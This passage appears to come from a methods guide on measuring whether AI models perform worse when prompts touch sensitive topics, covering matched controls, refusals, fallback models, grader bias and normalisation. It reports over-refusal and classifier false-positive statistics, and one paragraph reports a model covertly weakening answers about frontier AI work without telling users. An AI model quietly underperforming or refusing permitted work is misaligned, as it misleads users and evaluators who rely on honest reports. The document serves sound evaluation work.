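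The same table also shows why "no significant difference" is weak evidence of a match. The neutral adjectives had an average familiarity of 14,364, which is 27% higher than the negative adjectives' 11,338. The difference was not significant because familiarity varied so much within each group. With so few words, the test could miss a difference large enough to matter, so evaluators should report the size of each gap, whatever the p-value. Readers often can't check a match because the figures are missing. Among the 30 comparisons of negative and neutral words that Ferré and colleagues collected, 23% lacked figures for word length, 33% for frequency and 76% for concreteness.

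For separate question sets, the evaluator can estimate difficulty with reference models, meaning models other than the one under test. If they answer a sensitive question correctly 7 times out of 10, its partner should be a harmless question of the same type that they get right at about the same rate. Matching only the averages of the two sets isn't enough, because a set of half trivial and half impossible questions can have the same 50% average as a set of moderately difficult ones, even though hardly any answers in the first set could change. Questions also differ in how well they separate strong models from weak ones, which matters when the evaluator normalises the drop.

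Reference models may share the reaction the evaluator is looking for. If they also avoid questions about Xinjiang, those questions will look difficult, and the evaluator will pair them with harmless questions that really are difficult. Chance can also distort the match. A harmless question that the reference models got right 5 times out of 10 may be an easier one on which they happened to do badly. If the evaluator picks many such questions from an easy pool, the reference models will probably score higher on them next time. Running the reference models again on the selected questions shows whether the match holds.

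People can catch differences that no list of measures covers. Raters who don't know what result the evaluator expects can compare the two prompts in each pair. They will recognise the topic, so they won't be completely blind, but they can still judge which user seems to want a longer answer or which line sounds stranger in a coding prompt. They would surely have noticed such differences between the racist tweet and the professional report. If the pairs match well, raters should pick the control in about half of them. With 50 pairs, picking at random would give the control between 18 and 32 votes about 97% of the time. If the control user seemed to want more detail in 40 of the 50 pairs, the evaluator would need to rewrite the pairs.

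The control should also produce almost no refusals. If a model refuses 5% of the beekeeper prompts and none of the plain ones, the beekeeper line isn't harmless for that model. When the plain task already draws refusals, as questions about nerve agents might, the control's refusal rate should be no higher. Zero refusals in 100 runs can still miss a low refusal rate, because a model that refuses 3% of the time would produce that result about once in 20 attempts. Ruling out a 1% refusal rate with the same confidence takes about 300 runs without a refusal.

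### Adding a second, different control

A control can pass all these checks and still differ from the sensitive line in a way that matters. Beekeepers and Uyghur exiles will always differ in more than the attitude of the Chinese government. A second control should therefore share something with the sensitive line that the first one lacks. "Icelandic expatriates" would match the exiles in being a national or ethnic group living abroad, and "flood survivors" would match them in hardship. Both phrases fit the same 11-word line. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

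| Group in the added line | Score | Differential for the Uyghur line |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur exiles | 62 | – |
| Amateur beekeepers | 74 | 12 points |
| Icelandic expatriates | 73 | 11 points |
| Flood survivors | 66 | 4 points |

With only the beekeeper control, the evaluator would have attributed 12 points to the topic. The flood survivors' score suggests that any group in distress lowers the score by several points, which leaves about 4 points for whatever is specific to the Uyghur exiles. If all three controls had scored about 74, hardship and foreignness would have been much less likely explanations for the drop.

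The moderation experiment by Wang and colleagues included the neutral, workplace and politics introductions, plus two that kept politics as the topic and changed only the speaker. The table shows the percentage of the 5,000 harmless comments that each model wrongly flagged as toxic.

| Topic and speaker in the introduction | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something, someone | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
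| Workplace, a colleague | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| Politics, a politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| Politics, a Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| Politics, a Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the speaker may matter more than the topic. GPT-3.5 flagged almost the same share of comments from a Democrat discussing politics as from a colleague discussing the workplace. Changing the Democrat to a Republican raised the rate by 0.78 percentage points although the topic stayed the same, which is more than the 0.54-point difference between the politician and the colleague. GPT-4 flagged no more comments from the Democrat than from "someone", though its highest and lowest rates differ by only 13 comments.

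Wang and colleagues can't completely separate the effect of the topic from that of the speaker, because no introduction has a politician talking about the workplace or a colleague talking about politics. Adding both would cover every combination of topic and speaker. If politics raises the error rate with both speakers, the topic has an effect of its own. If the error rate rises with the politician on both topics and with the colleague on neither, the speaker is the better explanation.

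Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used several controls to narrow down an effect in this way in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave models 26 statements about one animal community and 13 about another, with the same ratio of good to bad behaviour (18 to 8 and 9 to 4), and then had them choose a teammate from one of the two. A model with no preference would choose each community half the time, but GPT-4o chose the one with fewer statements only 5% of the time. The cause could have been the larger number of statements about the other community, or that community's name or description.

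When both communities had 13 statements, GPT-4o chose the same community 37% of the time. That is still significantly below half, so the number of statements explains most of the imbalance but probably not all of it. Another control kept the numbers equal but gave one community a worse record, with 7 good statements and 6 bad ones. GPT-4o chose that community 30% of the time, which suggests it can take the record into account when the amount of information is the same. With only one control, the researchers would have left at least one of these explanations untested.

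### When the control carries the topic

An evaluator who keeps improving the match can end up with a control that contains the suspected feature. "Tibetan exiles" matches "Uyghur exiles" better than any of the groups in the table, because both phrases name an ethnic minority, suggest hardship and describe people living abroad. But the Chinese government also treats Tibetan exile groups as a threat, so the differential leaves out the effect that the evaluator is looking for. If the model scores 63 with the Tibetan line, the differential is 1 point, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the topic has no effect.

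An evaluator can catch this mistake by applying the written definition of the suspected feature to the control as well. Tibetan exiles clearly meet the definition and beekeepers clearly don't. A vague definition such as "sensitive groups" makes the mistake harder to see, because flood survivors might count as sensitive too.

A close control can be the right choice for a narrower claim. The Tibetan line would suit an evaluator who wanted to know whether the model treats Uyghurs differently from other groups that Beijing opposes. In the moderation experiment, comparing the Democrat with the Republican tests for a reaction to party but not to politics, because politics appears in both introductions.

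Deleting the sensitive name can also leave the topic in place. "An association of exiles from a Muslim minority in western China" doesn't contain the word "Uyghur", but a capable model will probably work out who they are. In a related test of five illusions, Bao and Srikumar removed the words that named or evaluated what they were manipulating, and left the characters, events and order of events unchanged. Three of the illusions stayed about as strong, and a fourth weakened but remained well above chance, so models can evidently pick up a feature from a description without the obvious words. A reworded version that kept those words gave results close to the original in most conditions, so rewording alone doesn't explain the changes that did occur.

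A line without the name works better as another sensitive condition than as a control. If the score stays low without the word "Uyghur", the model is reacting to more than the word. A recovery is harder to interpret, because the model may have reacted only to the name or may have failed to recognise the group without it. Bao and Srikumar make the same point about their cue words, which were part of the manipulation for some illusions.

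To check whether a control still suggests the topic, the evaluator can show the line to people who haven't seen the sensitive version and ask which controversies it brings to mind. Asking the model the same question in a separate conversation may also help, although a model can name a controversy that doesn't affect the code it writes.

When it isn't clear how close the control should be, the evaluator can run a close one and a distant one. In the invented example, the differential is 12 points against the beekeepers and 1 point against the Tibetan exiles. The model may be reacting to groups that Beijing opposes, or to political exiles of any kind. A line about Chilean exiles would help distinguish between these explanations.

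## Running both conditions: refusals, model switching and grading

Two well-matched lines can still produce a false differential if the test handles them differently. The sensitive line may trigger more refusals, have more requests switched to a weaker model, or influence the grader.

### Counting refusals

Suppose a model solves 80% of the coding tasks it attempts, whichever group the prompt mentions. It attempts all 100 tasks when the prompt includes the beekeeper line, but refuses 15 of them when the prompt includes the Uyghur line.

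| | Uyghur line | Beekeeper line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 15% | 0% | 15 points |
| Score among answered tasks | 68 of 85 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 0 points |
| Combined score, with refusals as errors | 68% | 80% | 12 points |

The differential is 12 points if refusals count as errors and zero if the evaluator leaves them out. An association choosing a coding assistant needs the combined score, because it would get 68 working programs instead of 80, while a researcher who wants to know whether the topic makes the code worse needs the score on answered tasks. The evaluator should report all three rows, since a combined score of 68% could also come from a model that refuses nothing and writes 12 more faulty programs.

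Evaluators need a rule for soft refusals before the run begins. If the model writes half of a program and declines the rest, the evaluator could keep the response among the answered tasks, score it as usual, and report the number of such responses in each condition. An evaluator who checks only the opening of each response would miss refusals that come later. In tests of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, the biology software company LatchBio found that most refusals outside the biosecurity benchmarks came after the model had started its analysis.

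An evaluator who excludes an item from one condition also has to exclude it from the other. Suppose the 15 refused tasks are hard, and the model solves only 6 of them with the beekeeper line but 74 of the other 85 with either line. If the evaluator drops the refused tasks from the Uyghur condition alone, the model scores 87% there and 80% in the control, so the sensitive topic seems to raise its score by 7 points. Dropping them from both conditions gives 87% in each and a differential of zero. If the conditions use separate question sets, the evaluator can do this only after pairing the questions one to one.

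The experiment with malicious and harmless users excluded pairs in this way. This makes the comparison fair, but only for the items the model answered in both conditions. A topic that makes a model refuse some items may also lower the quality of its answers to others. Excluding the refusals could then remove the items the topic affects most.

The evaluator can at least calculate how much the refusals could affect the result. In the table, the model solved 68 tasks and refused 15. If it had attempted those 15, it would have solved between 68 and 83. The control score was 80, so the topic's effect on coding skill could be anything from a 12-point loss to a 3-point gain. The width of this range equals the refusal rate, so the effect would be fairly clear with 2 refusals but not with 50.

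On one of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks. It almost always refused questions about pathogens but never refused those about model organisms such as zebrafish. LatchBio found it hard to compare the model's skill with that of Claude Opus 5, because the samples had shrunk and the attempted problems differed in difficulty. Comparing both models on the same 7 tasks would remove the difference in difficulty, but the sample would still be small.

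### When a different model answers

Fallback to another model became a practical problem for evaluators with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched the model in June 2026 with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for possible misuse. If they flagged a request related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competitor), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said it would tell users about each switch and that fewer than 5% of sessions involved one.

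Fallback can create a differential even when neither model reacts to the topic. If a sensitive line sends 30 of 100 tasks to a model that solves 60% of them, and the main model solves 80% of the other 70, the system scores 74%. With a harmless line that triggers no fallback, the main model handles all 100 tasks and the system scores 80%, so the 6-point differential comes entirely from switching models.

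The share of requests affected can be much larger on a test than in ordinary use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that fallback affected roughly 8% of tasks in one index of general ability and about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. It adds that Anthropic's apps switched affected requests to Opus 4.8 automatically, while its API returned a refusal unless the evaluator had turned fallback on.

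Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, ran Fable 5 with fallback because the model refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). It also calculated the score with the fallback answers counted as failures, and did the same for the later model (*Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

| Model and benchmark | Fallback answers scored normally | Fallback answers scored as failures |
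|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The overall index hardly changes even though the science score falls by almost 38 points, so a general score can hide a large effect in one subject.

On SRE Bench, fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The two percentages, 23% and 11%, correspond to 60 and 28 solved tasks, so Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%), and the system solved 32 of the other 195 (16%). The score is 42% if only the 67 tasks are counted, 23% if everything the system solved is counted, and 11% if tasks with fallback help are counted as failures. None of these can be taken as the score Fable 5.1 would have reached by attempting all 262 tasks itself, because the flagged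 tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

The same uncertainty affects Agents' Last Exam. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted, and 22.0% overall. The two groups contain different tasks, so the 5-point gap can't be attributed to the switch alone. The gap is also small. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a public set of 152 tasks, so if 35% of them were diverted, 5 points amount to about three tasks.

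### An effect of the system or of the model

A before-and-after comparison on the same benchmark avoids the problem of different tasks. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after the launch and later re-released it with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the two releases on a software benchmark. The score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on tasks about diagnosing faults, but only from 61.33% to 59.33% on tasks about building and connecting systems. With the building tasks as the control, the differential is 17.3 points.

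Mercor attributes the loss to the classifier, which flags a larger number of harmless debugging requests and sends them to Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents* reports that Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% on the diagnostic tasks. This supports the explanation, because the re-released system's score falls between those of the two models, as a mixture's would. If the diverted tasks were typical, about 73% of the diagnostic tasks would have to have gone to Opus 4.8 to produce the drop. Mercor doesn't say how many tasks were diverted, so this is only a rough check.

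Mercor also writes that the re-release "seems to struggle with diagnosis". This is true of the system, which is what customers will mostly care about, but it would be misleading about Fable 5 itself if Opus 4.8 was doing most of the diagnosing. A claim that the topic impairs the model's reasoning, or that the model holds back on purpose, needs evidence about the model itself.

The best evidence would come from running both conditions on the same model without the classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 comes close, since Anthropic describes it as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, but only selected partners had access to it at launch. Other evaluators can run the fallback model alone in both conditions, then compare the main model's scores on the items it answered itself in both. If neither comparison shows a differential and the combined system does, switching is the likely cause.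 The second comparison covers only items that passed the classifier in both conditions.

An evaluation can also test a classifier. The anonymous and undated *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used 120 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Every prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, and Opus 4.8 received the same prompts as a comparison.

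| Subject | Blocked with Fable 5 | Blocked with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The headline figure, 43 of 120 or 36%, means little by itself because it depends on the mix of subjects. The contrast between 32 of 45 ordinary biology, chemistry and medicine questions blocked and none of the 45 harmless controls is much more informative. It is too large to be chance, even in a single run. Other contrasts are weaker. The test emphasizes that high-school biology was blocked more often than virology, but a gap that large between two groups of 15 would arise about 10% of the time if both had the same underlying rate. None of the 15 computer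 security questions were blocked, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%.

Opus 4.8 answered everything, so the questions and the prompt don't trigger blocks on every Claude system. But this comparison changes both the model and the classifier, so it can't show by itself which one caused the blocks. The error message cited Anthropic's usage policy, which suggests it was the classifier. Anthropic's statement that the model rarely refuses harmless prompts also supports this, although that finding concerns areas such as wellbeing and bias rather than biology. The result also comes from one product at one time. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that biology and chemistry questions do not trigger fallback in the later Claude Opus 5.

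One of Fable 5's safeguards at first gave evaluators no visible sign to count. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model deliberately weakened its answers to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers protested within hours of the launch, and the next day the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

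Without a refusal or a switch to another model, an evaluation of AI engineering could have recorded the weakened answers as the model's best work. A matched control might have exposed the difference, for example by pairing tasks about training infrastructure with equally hard tasks about infrastructure for weather simulations.

### Graders that see the topic

Suppose the model writes identical programs for the exiles and the beekeepers, and a language-model grader reads each program together with its prompt. If the grader gives the exiles' programs lower scores, the differential will be positive even though the model did nothing different.

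Two experiments show that labels can change a grader's verdict even when the text stays the same. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six language models choose the better of two texts. A sentence after the texts gave an invented fact about each, such as the year it was written. The researchers then swapped the two labels and measured how much the share of verdicts for the first text changed. They used 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. The table shows the change in percentage points for four of the models on the creative texts. A positive number means the model favoured the first label in the column heading.

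| Grader | 2025 over 1950 | Educated over uneducated | Male over female | Black over White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 35 | −3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 65 | −6 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 46 | −2 | 8 |

The date and education labels had large effects, and the gender and ethnicity labels had small ones with no consistent direction. These are net changes, so verdicts that moved in opposite directions cancel out. The graders are also old models, and none of the labels named a politically sensitive group. The experiment shows that a grader can react to a label, but its reaction to "Uyghur exiles" could be anywhere from small to large.

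Reading the grader's explanations would not have revealed the problem. None of Claude 3 Haiku's explanations on the creative texts mentioned the dates, though the dates changed many of its verdicts. Ethnicity appeared in 25% of Gemma 3 27B's explanations on the factual texts, where the labels had no net effect on its choices.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models judge pairs of summaries that the same model had written to carry the same content. The judges saw the summaries with no labels, with correct labels for the type of system that wrote each one, with false labels, and with an impressive but uninformative badge. In a fifth condition, they saw the false labels first and then learned the true ones, and they changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. When they had to write down their evidence, with quotations, and then score only from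 those notes, they changed between 5% and 22%.

Those percentages probably overstate the effect of the labels, because none of the five conditions asks a judge to reconsider without a new label, and some models might change their answer simply because they are asked again. The false labels also gave mixed results. When judges were simply asked for a verdict, correct labels moved them towards the summary the labels favoured, but false labels had almost no such effect. If judges simply preferred one label, both would have moved them. The study reports no confidence intervals, so the evidence-first procedure is a promising precaution but has not been proven to work.

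The uninformative badge also moved the verdicts of several judges, so removing the cue before grading is safer than replacing it with a harmless one. The evaluator deletes the added line from the prompt that the grader sees and checks the responses for traces of it, such as an opening comment in the code that names the association. The evaluator can replace the name with a neutral placeholder in both conditions. Where possible, grading should use tests that run the code and check its output, because their results don't depend on who the code is for.

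The evaluator should also shuffle the responses from both conditions together before grading. If a human marks all the control answers in the morning and all the sensitive ones in the afternoon, any effect of fatigue will look like a topic effect. Language-model graders can also change between batches if their provider updates them.

Sometimes the grader needs the context, for example to judge whether a reply suits the user. The evaluator can then measure the bias by giving the grader identical answers under both labels. If it passes 74 of 100 programs with the beekeeper line and 69 of the same programs with the Uyghur line, the 5-point difference comes from the grader. That would make a 12-point differential in the main test much less convincing. The evaluator should fix the grading and score everything again rather than subtract the 5 points, because the grader's bias may differ between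 good and bad answers.

### Retesting only the correct answers

An evaluator may retest only the items that the model got right at baseline, because a wrong answer can't get worse. This creates a drop even without a cue. Suppose a model solves each item 80% of the time. At baseline, it solves about 80 of 100 items. If the evaluator reruns those 80 with nothing changed, the model will solve about 64 of them, so its performance on them appears to fall from 100% to 80%.

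The model passed some of the selected items by luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to the second run. This is regression to the mean. The 20 items it failed would show the opposite pattern, since it would pass about 16 of them on a second attempt, and the total would stay at 80.

The size of the artificial drop depends on how consistent the model is. Let *p* be the chance of solving a particular item, *m* the average of *p* over all items, and *v* its variance. The chance of solving an item twice is *p*², so the expected score on the retest is

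average of *p*² ÷ average of *p* = (*m*² + *v*) ÷ *m* = *m* + *v*/*m*

If the model has an 80% chance of solving each item, *v* is zero and the retest score is 80%. If it always solves half of the items and solves the others 60% of the time, *v* is 0.04 and the retest score is 85%. If it always solves 80 items and never solves the other 20, *v* is 0.16 and the retest score is 100%, so there is no artificial drop.

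A matched control on the same selected items removes most of the selection effect. If the model scores 100% on those items at baseline, 68% on the retest with the sensitive line and 80% with the harmless one, the drop from baseline is 32 points, but the difference between the two conditions is 12. The evaluator can also use one baseline run to select the items and a fresh one to measure the baseline score.

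Checking only surprising results causes the same problem in the opposite direction. An evaluator who sees 20 failures among 100 items in the sensitive condition might suspect a technical fault and rerun only those items. The model that solves each item 80% of the time would then solve about 16 of them and finish with 96%. Unless the control failures are also rerun, the sensitive topic will appear to improve the score.

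### Run order, sampling and logs

A provider can change a system partway through a test. If an evaluator had run the harmless debugging tasks on Mercor's benchmark before Fable 5's suspension and the sensitive ones after its return, the differential could have been around 19 points even if the topic had no effect. Evaluators should therefore run the two versions of each item close together in time, in separate conversations, and randomly choose which goes first.

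Both conditions also need the same number of runs, the same time and token limits, and the same rule for retries. Unequal numbers of runs bias a rule such as "solved at least once", though not an average score. A model with a 50% chance of solving an item meets that rule half the time with one run and 87.5% of the time with three. Repeated runs are expensive on long tasks. Sun and colleagues spent between $3 and $10 on each task and could repeat only some of their configurations. For their strongest configuration, the standard deviation across three runs was 2 or 3 points, depending on the difficulty level, so detecting a differential of that size on a similar test takes more than one run per condition.

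The software that runs the model through a task, called the harness, has to stay the same too. On one of its benchmarks, LatchBio recorded a refusal rate of 49.3% for Fable 5.1 in one harness and 16.8% in another. That 32.5-point difference could easily obscure a topic effect.

For every response, the log should record the item, the condition, the time, the harness version, any refusal or error, and the model that actually answered, which may differ from the one requested. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded switches to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event but not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. If the logs show 3 switches in the control condition and 30 in the sensitive condition, the evaluator knows before grading that the differential will partly measure the difference between two models.

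## Normalising the drop and testing the difference

An evaluator with separate sensitive and harmless question sets has four scores, one for each set before and after the change. Suppose every question has four options, and an added instruction lowers the score on the sensitive questions from 80% to 64% and on the harmless ones from 60% to 48%. The sensitive set lost 16 points and the harmless set 12, so the differential is 4 points. But the sensitive set started higher, so it could lose more points. Normalising a drop means expressing it relative to its starting score, so that drops from 80% and from 60% can be compared. The common ways of normalising lead to opposite conclusions in this example.

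### Four measures of the same drop

Let *p* be the baseline, *q* the score after the change and *g* the chance of guessing correctly, all as fractions. With four options, *g* is 0.25.

| Measure | Formula | Sensitive set | Harmless set | Which set lost more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | *p* − *q* | 16 points | 12 points | Sensitive |
| Share of baseline | (*p* − *q*) ÷ *p* | 20% | 20% | Neither |
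| Share of baseline, corrected for guessing | (*p* − *q*) ÷ (*p* − *g*) | 29% | 34% | Harmless |
| Odds ratio | [*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)] ÷ [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] | 0.44 | 0.62 | Sensitive |

The correction for guessing turns a score *p* into (*p* − *g*) ÷ (1 − *g*), which is 0 for a model that only guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The 1 − *g* cancels in a ratio of two corrected scores, which leaves the formula in the table. The score on the sensitive set started 55 points above chance and fell by 16, while the score on the harmless set started 35 points above chance and fell by 12.

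The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. On the sensitive set they fell from 4 to 1.78, a ratio of 0.44. A ratio of 1 would mean no change, and lower ratios mean larger losses.

### What each measure assumes

Each of the four measures implies a different prediction of how the sensitive set would have scored if the topic had made no difference. All four rest on the equal-drop assumption, but "equal" means something different for each measure.

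| Measure | What is equal in both sets | Predicted score on the sensitive set | Actual score of 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | Answers lost per 100 questions | 68% | 4 points lower |
| Share of baseline | Share of correct answers lost | 64% | The same |
| Corrected for guessing | Share of known answers lost | 61% | 3 points higher |
| Odds ratio | Factor by which the odds shrink | 71% | 7 points lower |

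The share of baseline is the right measure if the change spoils answers at random. If the instruction makes the model refuse one question in five, or put one answer in five in the wrong format, the model loses a fifth of its correct answers on either set. Scores of 80% and 60% would then fall to 64% and 48%, as in the example.

The correction for guessing fits a model that either knows an answer or picks an option at random. It is wrong for refusals, because a refused question scores zero and a guessed one scores 25% on average. The correction also depends on how well the model guesses. If the model can usually rule out one wrong option, *g* is a third, and the losses become 34% for the sensitive set and 45% for the harmless one.

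The odds ratio fits a change that makes every question harder by the same amount on the log-odds scale, which many statistical models of test difficulty use. Such a change takes more percentage points from a question that the model solves half the time than from one it nearly always solves. The difference in points is the easiest measure to understand, and it measures how many correct answers users lose. But predicting the same point drop for every set fails when scores are far from 50%, since a set that starts at 10% can't lose 12 points.

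Reading the lost answers often narrows the choice of measure. If most of them are refusals or formatting errors, the share of baseline is the natural measure. If they are wrong options spread evenly over the alternatives, the correction for guessing is more plausible. The evaluator can make this check on a pilot run and fix the measure before the main test, so that the result doesn't influence the choice. Reporting all four raw scores lets readers calculate the other measures themselves.

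Most of the disagreement disappears if both sets start from the same score. Suppose both start at 80%, and the sensitive set falls to 64% and the harmless one to 68%. The sensitive set loses more by every measure: 16 points against 12, 20% against 15%, 29% against 22% after correction for guessing, and an odds ratio of 0.44 against 0.53. With a common baseline, the set that ends lower has always lost more, so the measures can differ only on how much more. In the cue design, both conditions share a baseline because they use the same items, so the problem doesn't arise. It comes back when the evaluator compares two models, because an extra loss of 3 points for a model that starts at 95% may be as serious as an extra loss of 8 for one that starts at 70%.

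### Differences that vanish when the scale changes

Statisticians call a difference between two drops an interaction, because the effect of one factor (the change) depends on another (the topic). Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, warned psychologists that many interactions depend on the measurement scale. He imagined a memory experiment in which people recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the loss is larger in one condition than in the other. The larger loss may not mean that people forget faster in that condition, because the proportion of correct answers may not rise in a straight line with the quality of the stored information, which is what researchers care about. Loftus drew four possible curves linking the two. The difference in forgetting remained with two of them, disappeared with another and reversed with the last.

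Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an example from Loftus. On a 100-kilometre drive, going 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if your speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h.

Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps higher scores higher. Suppose the sensitive set had fallen from 80% to 55% and the harmless set from 60% to 58%. The sensitive set lost more on any such scale, because its fall covers the harmless set's entire fall and more. In the original example, the ranges (80 to 64 and 60 to 48) don't overlap, so which set lost more depends on how much skill a point represents in each range. If an evaluator knows that each further gain in skill adds less to the score than the one before, they can conclude that a fall from 80% to 64% represents a larger loss of skill than a fall from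 60% to 48%.

Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, argue for a stricter rule, that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable. Here the three effects are the gap between the sets, the drop common to both and the interaction. In the example, the sets differ by 18 points on average and the change lowers scores by 14, so the 4-point interaction is by far the smallest effect and cannot be interpreted under this rule.

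Few researchers seem to check whether a change of scale could remove an interaction. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and found only four that clearly survive any rescaling. They also asked 100 people, mostly psychology students and staff, to judge a conclusion based on an interaction that rescaling could remove, and only four identified the problem.

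Many of the other interactions in the journal were borderline cases, in which one of the two groups showed no effect. This pattern would be useful in an AI evaluation. If the harmless score stays the same and the sensitive score falls, no rescaling can remove the difference, because a drop of zero is zero on every scale. But the evaluator has to show that the harmless drop is close to zero, and a non-significant test isn't enough to establish that.

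A control's score may also stay flat because it is near a ceiling or a floor. A change that cuts the odds of a correct answer to a third lowers a score of 70% to 44%, but a score of 98% only to 94%. A four-option set that starts at 30% can lose only 5 points before the model is guessing. Ratings have the same limits. *Calibrating the Instrument* (Degli Esposti, 2026) describes ceilings and floors in the trust ratings that simulated residents gave after strongly worded messages from their council. Wagenmakers and colleagues regard ceilings and floors as the visible symptom of the scale problem, which can also occur in the middle of the range.

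### When a general weakness looks specific

Even equal baselines don't guarantee a fair comparison between question sets. Loren and Jean Chapman found the reason in research on schizophrenia. Patients did worse than other people on almost every task, so investigators looked for tasks on which patients did especially badly. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (Chapman and Chapman, 1984), the Chapmans recall that contradictory findings puzzled them until they began to suspect that many of these special deficits reflected only the general one. A generally weaker group falls furthest behind on the test with the highest reliability and the widest spread of scores, and such tests tend to consist of questions of medium difficulty. Chapman and Chapman (1973) wrote that artefacts clouded the findings of most such studies.

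The same thing can happen with two question sets on which a model scores 50%. Suppose it solves every sensitive question half the time. Of the harmless questions, it solves half 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. Now a change that has nothing to do with the topic cuts the odds on every question to a third:

| | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions, all at 50% | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
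| Harmless questions, half at 95% and half at 5% | 50% | 44% | 6 points |

The differential is 19 points, even though every question became harder by the same amount. Switching between the four measures would not remove it, because the baselines are equal and the sensitive set ends lower on all of them.

The Chapmans' remedy was to match the tests on reliability, score distribution, and the mean, variance and distribution of item difficulty, using only healthy people to set the standard. In an AI evaluation, reference models take the place of the healthy people. Strauss (2001), in *Demonstrating specific cognitive deficits*, describes the requirement as comparable discriminating power, meaning that the two tests separate strong from weak performers equally well.

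Discriminating power is hard to measure. In 1978 the Chapmans suggested using true score variance, the part of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than measurement error. But a later simulation study, *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power*, points out that nobody had systematically examined how true score variance relates to discriminating power.

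An evaluator can roughly check whether a general loss of ability could explain the difference by testing a model that is weaker for reasons unrelated to the topic, such as a smaller model from the same family. If the smaller model scores 20 points lower on the sensitive set but only 10 points lower on the harmless one, a general loss of ability could produce a difference without any reaction to the topic. This check is imperfect because smaller models may know especially little about obscure events, which sensitive questions may cover more often.

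### Selectivity, an earlier score-minus-control measure

Machine-learning researchers have used a similar subtraction to interpret probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal activity. If a probe succeeds, the model may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned the task by itself. To help distinguish these explanations, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained the same probes on a control task that gave each word the same random label every time it appeared. A probe can do well on that task only by memorising the labels. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

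| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes look equally good on the real task alone. The control shows that the neural network probe can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% score is much weaker evidence about the language model.

Like the differential, selectivity depends on how well the control matches the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises Hewitt and Liang's control because the word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control. The best strategy for the control is pure memorisation, which makes it a different kind of task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probing method scored 74.48% on random labels. It would have ranked last in the study on selectivity,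 although the study's other results suggested the opposite.

The more recent *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) matches the control more closely. It used probes to predict which internal states from a model's reasoning would help the model solve a task. Early states helped more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other pattern. The real probes outperformed this control in all 50 comparisons at the layers the study focuses on.

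### The differential needs its own test

A standard error shows roughly how far a score would typically move if the evaluator drew a new sample of similar questions. With 500 independent questions and a score near 70%, it is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) = 0.0205, or about 2.05 points

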